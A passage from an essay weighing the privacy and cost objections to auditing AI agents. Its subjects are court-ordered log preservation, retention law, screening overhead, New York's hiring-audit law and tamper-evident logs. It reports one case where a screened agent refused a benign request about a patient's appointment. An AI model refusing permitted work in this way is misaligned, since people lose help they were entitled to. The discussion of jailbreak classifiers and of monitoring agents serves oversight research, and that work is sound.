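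OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put that at over a thousand for each of about 15.4 million conversations and, as News Plaintiffs quote her, called the data unusable. OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", supplied a version with fewer of them in January. This is a rare real test of whether a redacted record can still be audited, and the first attempt failed. Wang still allowed for de-identification in March 2026, when she ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify them in light of her rulings on the first sample. These logs predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop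 ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI could have saved only the conversations that mentioned the news organisations' content. In January 2025 it told the court that it had no existing means of doing so. If that was true, the judge had to choose between saving nearly everything and letting evidence disappear. News Plaintiffs now claim that OpenAI had already been searching conversations for their content. They also say that it kept deleting conversations after the order, and had to replace more than a million in the sample as a result. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting its ability to search. If the news organisations are right about the searches,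 a much narrower order was possible, and a great many people needlessly lost the ability to delete their chats.

In either case, what the users had been told about their chats didn't decide the matter. OpenAI had stored the conversations to run a service, and the news organisations wanted them as evidence of copying. The same could happen to the email company. It may say in its privacy policy that it will open its audit record only to investigate complaints about the agent, but in a lawsuit a competitor can ask for the record as evidence of the company's prices, or a dismissed employee can ask for it to show how managers treated her. The record would probably be more useful to them than unsorted chats, because it is already organised to show who did what.

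However, the case gives privacy critics only limited support. The news organisations received de-identified conversations, not unrestricted access to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it set up controls to stop them copying or printing material that wasn't directly relevant. The case also shows that deletion can deprive other people of evidence. OpenAI had publicly called the reproduction of articles "a rare bug". If it had erased every conversation, nobody could have checked that claim against users' real conversations.

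### Services that keep nothing

A company can avoid such orders by having nothing to hand over. OpenAI offers some business customers *zero data retention*, which means it never logs their prompts or its answers. The preservation order didn't affect these customers, because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. TechRepublic reported that organisations were scrambling to adopt such agreements after the order, so forcing a company to keep records may lead its customers to opt out of having their data stored at all.

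With such a contract, the company in the email example could still log its agent's actions on its own computers, but nobody else would have a copy. Suppose the company says that the model put the account number in the email, while the customer suspects that the company's own software did. OpenAI's logs might have settled the argument, but without them the only record belongs to the company, which is a party to the dispute. OpenAI also couldn't search its zero-retention customers' past requests to find out when a fault began or how many people it affected.

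Outsiders can verify very little about such a service. The customer has a contractual promise, and perhaps a right to have someone inspect the provider's systems, but can't tell on its own whether a server kept a copy.

Apple tried to give people something they could check. Its *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process by itself. Apple's published description of the design is roughly this:

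1. The servers use a person's data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards.
2. Apple's own staff have no special access that would let them read the data while a server is working on them.
3. Apple publishes the server software and enters a fingerprint of each version in a public log that accepts only additions.
4. The iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running a version in that log can read it.

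Outside researchers can therefore inspect the software for code that would keep or leak data, and they have good grounds to believe that the servers run the software they inspected. This gives users more assurance than a contract would. But the researchers learn only how the servers treat requests in general. If the service gave someone a dangerous answer, Apple couldn't look it up. Testers could still audit the model's general behaviour, but the only evidence of that particular answer would be on the user's phone.

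That evidence may exist, since an iPhone can export a report of the requests it recently sent to the service. Leaving the record with the person it concerns is close to the best result a privacy critic could hope for, but it does little for other people. The customer in the email example never used the agent and was only mentioned in its email, so a record on the employee's phone would leave her dependent on the employee.

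OpenAI has said that it is developing something similar for ChatGPT, with messages encrypted on the user's own device so that even OpenAI can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems and could pass only serious ones, such as a threat to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. If the encryption worked as described, a court could order OpenAI to keep every message and still get nothing readable. But no one could examine an incident unless the automated systems had flagged it as serious, and if they failed to flag a mistake, OpenAI would have no readable evidence of it.

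### The law on keeping and deleting

European law can require an organisation to delete personal data or to keep them. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose. It may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, or use them for an incompatible purpose. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, but an organisation can refuse if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs them to bring or defend a legal claim.

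These exceptions cover less than a company might hope. An American court order isn't an obligation under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so by itself it doesn't satisfy the exception for legal duties. OpenAI and the news organisations may have agreed to release European conversations from the order partly because storing them was hard to justify under European law, though their agreement gave no reason. The exception for legal claims is also hard to apply to everyone's data. A company that has received a complaint about one email has a good reason to keep that email, but a much weaker reason to keep ten thousand others in case somebody complains about them.

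The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires records for high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 12, makers must build these systems to log events automatically throughout their working life. Articles 19 and 26 require the makers, and the organisations that use the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that only sends customers routine emails would usually fall outside these rules.

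The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The six-month minimum does not apply where other EU or national law provides otherwise, and Articles 19 and 26 specifically mention data-protection law. The AI Act also requires logs of events, which need not include everything a person typed. Article 12 lists minimum contents for a log only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These contents include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match.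 Privacy regulators do not oppose logging as such. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations log what users do in systems that process personal data and generally keep these logs for between six months and a year.

The laws are compatible partly because the AI Act requires so little. An employer could arguably satisfy it with a log of times, software versions and scores that leaves out the job applications. A rejected applicant who believes the system misread her CV could not prove it from such a log. If she learned of the problem in the seventh month, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the log.

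Audits for discrimination raise the opposite problem, because they need data that a cautious company would never collect. To find out whether a hiring system rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin, an auditor has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to data on sex or age. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed the makers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only where it was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They had to delete the data once they had corrected the bias, and they couldn't give other parties access to it. These rules sensibly protect applicants, but they suit a company checking itself much better than an independent auditor who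 wants to repeat the check. A company that collects no data on ethnicity avoids these restrictions, but it can't tell whether it discriminates against the applicants it rejects.

### Auditing as a purpose

Defenders of auditing can fairly reply that data minimisation does not ban records, because finding out what an agent did when someone complains can itself be a purpose that justifies holding data. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which is hard to do without records. The people in the record may also need it to challenge what an agent did. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, hold that people whose requests or data an agent works with should be able to contest its actions afterwards. If the company protected a customer's privacy by deleting the email that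 disclosed her account number, it would also destroy her proof of the disclosure.

But a company that states a purpose must still show that it needs these particular data to achieve it, and how much it needs depends on how it describes the purpose. Oswal, for example, found no rule for authorising emails that depended on their text, so in his system the text never leaves the customer's computers and the log holds only a hash of the full request. This is excellent minimisation if the purpose is to check whether the agent had permission to write to an outside address, but the log then lacks the most important evidence for a complaint that the email said too much. Describing the purpose as "accountability" would make almost any detail seem necessary, though the GDPR's demand for a specified and explicit purpose should rule that out. A purpose such as "to settle complaints about emails sent to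 customers in the past six months" has a much better chance of meeting that demand.

Even then, the company would have to explain why a smaller record wouldn't be enough. At present it would struggle, because Nian and colleagues leave open which reduced records are good enough to audit. It would have no measurements to cite if a regulator asked why it kept the full text of every email, or if a customer asked why it had kept only a hash.

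The reply also fails because the purpose written in a privacy policy binds only the company. It does not stop a thief from taking the record, and Wang's order shows how far a court can override a company's promises to its users.

The hardest cases are those in which the existence of a record is itself dangerous. A charity might use an agent to find places in shelters for people fleeing violent partners, and a record of the agent's messages could reveal where someone is hiding. Even if the charity encrypted the record, restricted access and deleted everything after a month, a partner's lawyer might ask for it or a dishonest employee might open it during that month. But if the charity keeps nothing and the agent sends a woman to the wrong address, nobody may ever find out why. A privacy critic can openly accept that risk or say that the charity should give the job to a person instead of an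 agent, and the legitimacy of auditing as a purpose refutes neither answer.

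## The cost case against auditing, and what has been measured

If the charity decides that a log of its agent's messages is safe enough to keep, it still has to pay for keeping it. A critic can concede that writing the log costs almost nothing and still object to the cost of everything that follows. Someone has to store the log, screen it for signs of trouble and decide whether each warning is real. If a law or a customer requires proof, the charity also has to hire an outsider to certify the result.

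Srikumar and Nguyen describe these costs for a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. If the bank logs every call to a model, every step of reasoning and every exchange with another agent, they argue, keeping and processing the data becomes impractically expensive. A bigger budget wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because several companies hold parts of the data and don't share them. The bank could use a second AI model to look for mistakes, but would then pay for more computing with every client. A person would also have to decide whether each judgement the second model flagged was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking and practice in sorting alerts. In cybersecurity, Srikumar and Nguyen note, analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of professionals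 in security operations centres experience burnout.

They conclude that companies should build better monitoring soon. A critic could conclude the opposite by looking at who pays and who benefits. A firm with ten employees and a firm with ten thousand both need software, written rules and at least one person who can judge an alarm, so the small firm pays far more per email. The company also pays for a record that may be used as evidence against it, while the customer whose account number leaked benefits for free. If this is right, a cheaper way to write the log would not solve the problem, because most of the expense is elsewhere.

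This case depends on what auditing costs, and for a long time people mostly guessed. In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and Zweig argued that anyone who demands more openness about an automated system must weigh the cost. They sorted possible measures into "low cost" and "high cost" by their own estimate, and added that the real costs would have to be worked out, by sector or even by system, before setting requirements. Researchers have since measured some of these costs for AI agents.

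### What recording adds

Nian and colleagues report timings for Aegis, their software layer for checking and recording tool calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their flight recorder, which links its entries with hashes and publishes a fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attached a receipt to each claim an agent made, linking it to its source and the steps that led to it. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a second AI model check an agent's messages for private information before the agent sent them. They counted tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for model use.

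| Source | Activity | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Checking and recording a tool call | 8.3 milliseconds at the median; over 23 for the slowest 1% | 1,000 consecutive calls |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Writing a tamper-evident entry | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | 10,000 synthetic events, repeated 30 times on one computer |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Publishing fingerprints | $2.30 per 100,000 events | 100 transactions on a test network, at assumed prices |
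| Hu and colleagues | Adding a receipt | 16.9% more storage; 0.47 milliseconds to check | Average per run of the agent |
| Wang and Zhang | Screening with a second model | 2.07 to 2.21 times the tokens | 389 tasks with invented personal data, five different agents |

The delay from recording is too small to matter. Nian and colleagues estimate that a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the 8.3 milliseconds for both the check and the record lengthens a step by less than 1%. The flight recorder's figures also overstate what its protection adds, because an ordinary text log on the same computer took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The structured fields and linked hashes added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to that. Bindschaedler and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replayed real coding tasks, although the tasks produced only 38 events and included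 no approvals or handovers between agents.

Hu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without receipts and found no difference in how often the agent succeeded. Checking a receipt took less than half a millisecond. Running the agent again to see whether it would repeat its steps took almost 17 seconds, about 36,000 times as long. So an auditor has time to check that every record is intact, but testing a record by repeating the work takes about as long as the original work.

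### A budget for a million runs

These figures are small because they are for single events, and a large company has a great many events. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day with 1,000 events each. At 512 bytes an event, the log grows by

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 512 bytes = 512 gigabytes a day

before the company has stored a single email or query result. The table gives a rough daily cost once the company has six months of records, the minimum that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems. It assumes that each event comes with 20 kilobytes of content, that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, and that a reviewer earns $40 an hour and needs five minutes per alarm.

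| Item | Working | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the log | 92 terabytes | About $60 |
| Storing the content | 3,600 terabytes | About $2,400 |
| Publishing a fingerprint every minute | 1,440 at about 0.23 cents | About $3 |
| Reviewing false alarms | 12,000 alarms × 5 minutes | $40,000 |

The false-alarm rate comes from a test of Aegis, which blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had prepared but also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. The budget assumes that the company checks only one call per run, the one that sends the email. That makes a million checks a day and, if all the emails are harmless, 12,000 false alarms. Reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company checked all billion events, it would have 12 million false alarms and need 125,000 reviewers.

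A real company would also pay for backups and an index to make the log searchable. But even if storage cost ten times as much as the table assumes, it would cost less than reading the alarms. The critic is therefore right that reading the alarms is the larger burden.

The 1.2% is uncertain because six errors in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%, which would mean between 5,500 and 26,000 false alarms a day. The harmless calls in the test were simple ones, such as reading a file or querying a database, and a check might wrongly flag emails to customers more often. The check caught all 48 attacks, but that doesn't rule out a miss rate of around 6% on similar ones.

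Even a detector that caught every bad email would leave reviewers with a dull job if it raised this many false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 discloses too much. The company then has 100 bad emails a day among about 12,100 alarms, so a reviewer dismisses about 120 false alarms for each real one. She is unlikely to read the later alarms as carefully as the first.

The cost of publishing fingerprints depends heavily on how often the company publishes them. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, publishing a fingerprint after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, which comes to $23,000 a day for a company that logs a billion events daily. But a fingerprint costs the same whether it covers a hundred events or a million. If the company combined all its runs and published once a minute, it would pay about $3 a day, and an intruder could rewrite at most the last minute of records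 unnoticed. The cost also depends on the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues used the fees of a cheap secondary network, and they put the price on the main Ethereum blockchain at $6,885 per 100,000 events, about 3,000 times as much.

### Paying for the reading

Storing slightly more data in each log entry can save a lot of reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and tried to find the policy check that applied to it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant one. At five minutes a match, reviewing the results would take about six and a half hours with the text search and five minutes with the structured fields. The real saving is probably smaller, because they wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain text search rather than a mature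 commercial tool. Still, a company that drops the structured fields to save 200 bytes an event may lose more in review time than it saves in storage.

Once the right entry has been found, somebody still has to judge it. Hu and colleagues tampered with receipts in 144 trials, and their software rejected every one. But their simplest test of whether a source supports a claim, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. On 384 pairs of claims and sources that people had labelled, a stricter rule wrongly accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the word-matching test. In the case of the email, a receipt might show which row of the database the account number came from, but not whether the recipient was entitled to see the number.

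A company could use another AI model to make that judgement, which is roughly what Wang and Zhang did. Their second model listed the personal information the agent had read, then allowed, softened or blocked each outgoing message. Agents leaked something protected in 17.8% of tasks, down from 46.8%, and remained about as helpful as before. Three AI models scored the leaks, and no human has yet checked the scores.

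Adding the second model raised token use from about 37,000 per task to about 77,000. The second model used only about a quarter of the new total. More than half of the increase came from the agent, which had to process a longer text that included the second model's notes. The cost in dollars may well more than double, however, because the second model writes about six times as much as the agent, and providers usually charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads. If they charge five times as much, the cost per task nearly triples.

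Whether this is expensive depends on how often the agent would otherwise leak. At the leak rate in the experiment, the company would spend about 137,000 extra tokens for each leaking task it prevented, or around 70 cents at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens. But Wang and Zhang chose tasks in which an agent is likely to leak. If only one ordinary task in a thousand would leak, and the second model stopped the same proportion of leaks, preventing one would cost about $320. That may be worth spending to protect an account number, but it is hardly worth it to keep a customer's first name out of a message.

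Screening also has a cost in work that doesn't get done. In one of Wang and Zhang's tasks, a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The second model rejected two drafts in a row, the second of which only confirmed that the appointment was on the schedule, and the agent ended up refusing to share any details. Nothing leaked, but the judges gave the reply zero for helpfulness. (Such failures were no more common with the second model than without it.)

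### Whether the overhead can fall

The best evidence that screening can become cheaper comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *constitutional classifiers* are models that check conversations for attempts to trick Claude into giving forbidden help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

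*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that works in two stages. A *linear probe*, which is a simple calculation on the signals inside the model, checks all the traffic, and heavier classifiers then examine whatever the probe finds suspicious. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this brought the extra cost down from 23% to about 1%. The saving is easy to reproduce on paper. If the light check costs *a*, the heavy check costs *b*, and a fraction *f* of the traffic needs the heavy check, the total is

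cost = *a* + *f* × *b*

With *b* at 23.7% and a light check that adds nothing to the total, the total stays at or below 1% only if no more than about 4% of the traffic goes to the second stage. So the method works where suspicious cases are rare and the light check can recognise them. The heavy check never runs on cases that the light check wrongly lets through, so the method misses them.

The critic's claim that overhead is prohibitive looks much weaker after a fall from 23% to 1% within a year. However, not every company can copy Anthropic. A linear probe needs access to the model's internals, which a business renting the model over the internet doesn't have. Anthropic was also looking for a fairly stable kind of misconduct across an enormous number of conversations, so it could spread the engineering cost over all of them. Whether an email discloses too much depends on the customer, the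 recipient and the task, so a bank that wanted a cheap first check would have to develop it from its own cases. Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge that most businesses haven't yet made this kind of investment.

The total cost of checking agents may keep rising even if each check gets cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools that agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, so more of what agents do is worth checking. They also quote a warning from Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring its own agents that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them."

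Srikumar and Nguyen propose spending on monitoring according to risk. They say companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. They want companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications far more closely than one that summarises meetings. This is sensible, but it concedes something to the critic, because it means companies should monitor some agents only lightly.

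### What happened when a city required audits

New York City has already required companies to pay for audits of AI, though of hiring software and not of agents. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use automated tools for choosing candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The central measure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

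impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8.

Few employers seem to have complied at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months. Employers could easily avoid the audits, so the low count doesn't prove that audits cost too much. The law effectively lets employers decide whether it covers them, and an employer that doesn't disclose its software is hard to catch. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500 and up.

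The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reposted the Comptroller's summary, adds that the city's agency had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish audits. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a vendor's website, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one.

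If those numbers are typical, the agency catches about one violation in eighteen, and an employer that skips the audit can expect to pay less than $30 for a first offence, which is less than any serious audit costs. The small number of audits is therefore weak evidence about whether audits are affordable, because employers would have had reason to skip even a cheap one. It is better evidence that a duty to audit also costs the government money, because the government has to find employers that ignore the law, handle complaints and check the published summaries. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists failings in all of these tasks and reports that the city has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

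The benefits of the audits are doubtful too. Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's metrics, argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias, and shows that it failed on real recruitment data. For example, if half the men and half the women score above the median, the measure shows equality, even if those men score around 90 and those women around 65. An employer that interviews only candidates who score above 80 would then interview no women.

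The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer that wants to save money can therefore look for an auditor who will do the least. A low price for such an audit would be a poor guide to the price of one that could find discrimination.

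However, the routine parts of an audit can become cheaper. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to carry out the law's tests. They had trouble with the reliability of the data and with which groups the tests include, and software for calculating ratios can't solve either problem. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a way to record the evidence behind an AI system's claims. It argues that an auditor of a closed hiring system has to rebuild each candidate's score from logs, and that a system which recorded the evidence properly would spare the auditor this work. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on a real audit.

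### Who pays

In New York the employer pays for the audit, but most of the benefit goes to applicants who might otherwise suffer discrimination. Agents create the same mismatch. The company that runs an agent gets some of the benefit, since a good record helps it fix faults and defend itself against false complaints. But when a company says that auditing isn't worth the cost, it is usually counting only its own share of the benefit, and its customers might reach a different conclusion from the same figures.

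This weakens the critic's case but doesn't defeat it. If most of the benefit goes to other people, companies will keep fewer records than they should, and a law requiring more may be justified. But the law could also require too much, and to show that it doesn't, a defender of auditing needs to estimate the harm that records prevent or help put right. Wang and Zhang's leak rates are a start, but they measure the benefit of stopping a message before the agent sends it. Nobody has measured how much better off customers are because a company could reconstruct a mistake afterwards. Srikumar and Nguyen say that monitoring always costs more to build after a breach than in advance, but they offer no figures for either.

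The burden on small firms is easier to estimate. Suppose that software, legal advice and a part-time reviewer cost a company $100,000 a year, whatever its size. The company with a million runs a day would pay about three hundredths of a cent per run, while a company with 100 runs a day would pay $2.74, which could easily exceed what the agent saves it. Better compression wouldn't help the smaller company, because its log grows by only about 51 megabytes a day.

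One response is to require audits of companies that can afford them. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. The fixed cost of an audit is small compared with what these companies spend on their models, so the objection about small firms has little force against such a law. But a small firm that runs an agent would still need its own records to answer a complaint about an email.

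Another response is to share the fixed costs. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for agents' logs, covering which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. Vendors could then sell the same recording and screening software to thousands of firms, and a small firm would pay a subscription instead of hiring engineers. The work of reviewing would be harder to share. A vendor's software can flag an email that contains an account number, but the firm still needs someone who knows whether the customer had asked for it.

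## Whether a record can prove what happened without revealing it

A small firm that rents its recording software from a vendor may end up sending the vendor its customers' emails. It can avoid this by keeping the emails on its own computers and sending only their hashes to the vendor's log. Cryptographers have known for decades how to make such a log hard to falsify. It is less settled how much the hashes reveal and how much an auditor can conclude from them.

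### One entry among a million

The simplest method is a *hash chain*. The software hashes the first log entry and writes the result into the second. It then hashes the second entry, including that hash, and writes the result into the third, and so on. If someone later changes the first entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the second. Correcting the second entry changes its hash too, so hiding the change means rewriting every later entry. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

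An entry can contain only the time, the tool's name and a hash of the email, while the email is stored elsewhere. Anyone can then check the chain without reading the emails.

A hash chain doesn't protect its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000, the chain exposed the changes at nine of them but missed the one at the end. Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that an entry halfway through a log of a million is connected to the end, an auditor has to recompute half a million hashes.

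A *Merkle tree*, or tree of hashes, solves both problems. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting hashes together. The single hash at the top depends on all four records, so changing any record changes the top hash. The company can prove that record 3 is in the tree with an *inclusion proof*, which reveals only two other hashes: the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. An auditor who has record 3 and the top hash can use these two hashes to recompute the top hash and check that it matches.

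The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. For a million entries the calculation is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The auditor hashes the entry for the disputed email, combines that hash with the first hash the company sends, combines the result with the second, and so on. If she arrives at the top hash after 20 steps, the entry was in the log when the company computed that top hash. She has seen no other entry, and if the entry holds only a hash of the email, she hasn't seen the email either.

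The application to logs owes most to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). Crosby and Wallach assumed that whoever keeps the log can't be trusted, and that auditors check on the keeper by challenging them. The keeper must be able to prove that a given entry is still in the log and that today's log is consistent with the one the auditors saw earlier. Existing cryptographic methods were too slow for this, but in their tests, Crosby and Wallach's tree handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. Nian and colleagues name this work as the foundation of their integrity condition.

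Later measurements fit the arithmetic. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a recorder for agents that run on people's own computers. Its proofs took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach's figure of 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

### Publishing the top hash

A hash tree doesn't stop the person who controls the computer from changing the email, rebuilding the whole tree and presenting the new top hash as the original. Zhang acknowledges that the recorder doesn't defend against this. A dishonest company could also keep two logs and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator, and each log would pass every check.

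The remedy is *anchoring*, which means publishing the top hash somewhere the company can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide the log into batches called epochs and build a tree for each. If *M* is the top hash of the tree for epoch *t*, the company publishes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each published value depends on the one before it, so the company can't remove a whole epoch unnoticed. In their tests, anchoring was the only layer that exposed a second version of the log, and it did so in all ten attempts.

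To publish each top hash, the company could give its auditor a signed copy, use a timestamping service, add the hash to a public log that someone else runs, or put it on a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, all of these except the blockchain require the two sides to have agreed beforehand whose key or service to trust. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may suit two firms better if they have already settled on an auditor. The recipient of the disputed email never agreed to anything with the company, so she has the best reason to want the hash published somewhere neutral. Seyedkazemi Ardebili offers another safeguard, in which independent witnesses sign each top hash so that whoever runs the log can't show different histories to different auditors.

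Anchoring only protects what the company has already published. If an intruder takes over the recorder at noon, nobody can trust the entries written after noon. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

### The email in three tiers

A company that wants to stop bad emails, and not only record them, has to give the checking software some information about each one. As Oswal pointed out, software can't apply a rule about outside recipients to a hash. His solution, published in August 2026, is to decide field by field what the checking service may see. The table shows what happens to an email, his worked example.

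| Field | What leaves the company's computers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's full address | Only the domain, "customer.com" | A rule may forbid email to outsiders, but the person's name doesn't matter to it |
| Size of the text | The exact figure, 2,048 bytes | A rule may need it, and it identifies nobody |
| Fingerprints of the attachments | Only their number, two | No rule asks which files they are |
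| Subject line, with a patient's number | Nothing | No rule needs it |

Oswal calls a reduced version, such as the domain, a *projection*. If nobody has classified a field, the software sends nothing from it, as with the subject line.

The software on the company's computer hashes the complete request before reducing it. It then sends the hash and the reduced fields to the checking service, which applies the rules. The log records the decision and the hash.

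This order matters because a company will change what it discloses, while the log is permanent. If the software hashed the reduced version instead, and the company stopped disclosing the number of attachments in March, the hashes from February and April would cover different fields. An auditor would need the right list of fields for each date, and someone could mislead her by tampering with the lists. If the software always hashes the complete request, each hash covers every field, whatever the company disclosed at the time. Oswal added the scheme to a log that already had entries, and the old entries remained valid. An auditor who later obtains the original request can hash it and confirm that it matches the logged hash, including the subject line that the service never received.

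However, the request in Oswal's example contains the size of the email's text but not the text, so the hash would be the same whether the email disclosed an account number or contained a harmless message of the same length. To settle the complaint in our example, the company would have to include the text, or a hash of it, in the request. This is easy to do, but the company has to plan for it before sending the email.

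The disclosure rules are easy to change, which is also a danger. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line, the service receives every subject line from the next email on. The agent keeps working as before, so nothing alerts the company. Oswal lets customers set a limit on their own computers that the service can't override, but the limit is off by default.

### What the reduced fields still give away

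Oswal analyses what someone could learn from each projection. The domain of a large public email provider reveals almost nothing about the recipient, but the domain of a small firm can identify the firm, and a few months of domains would show whom the company deals with. The log also contains the name of any outside service the agent calls. A call to a specialist medical service suggests something about a person's health even if the person isn't named, and Oswal says he has no remedy for this. His best projection replaces the person being paid with a yes or no answer to whether that person is on the company's approved list. The rule depends only on that answer, so nothing else needs to be disclosed.

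His reference set of rules covers 19 fields. Of these, 11 leave the company's computers in their original form, six leave as projections and two never leave. He emphasises that the eight protected fields include the identifying ones. But he wrote the reference set himself, and a real company's rules might need to protect more.

One of Oswal's projections failed to remove an identifier from a file path. It looked for parts of the path that were all digits or matched a standard identifier format, so it missed "patient-record-778812", where the number was attached to words. A test caught the mistake by searching the entire output for the patient's number, not just the field where it should have been. Oswal then dropped the last part of the path. This also removes the file extension, so the company can no longer write a rule that allows an agent to open only spreadsheets. He concludes that discarding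 a whole component is safer than trying to clean it, a useful warning for anyone who plans to protect a record by blanking out names.

The design also requires everyone to trust the software on the company's computer. Only that software has access to the full request, so only it can compute the hash, and the checking service can't verify that the hash came from the real email rather than an invented one. Oswal gives reasons not to worry much about this: the software has to prove which machine it runs on, the company can recompute the hashes from its own files, and a company that forged a hash would be forging evidence about itself.

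The last of these reassures the company that buys from the vendor more than it reassures that company's own customers. If a customer complains that the company's agent leaked her account number, the company has a motive to forge evidence about itself. Oswal says his main concern is an operator who alters the log afterward, and the design addresses this. He has tried it only in a small number of private pilots and hasn't yet released the code that would let outsiders check his analysis.

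### A key for each entry

Oswal's log can confirm a copy of the email but can't supply one. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full content of each event in encrypted form, stored apart from the log, and give each event its own key. The keys come from a single master secret:

epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)

event key = HKDF(epoch key, event number)

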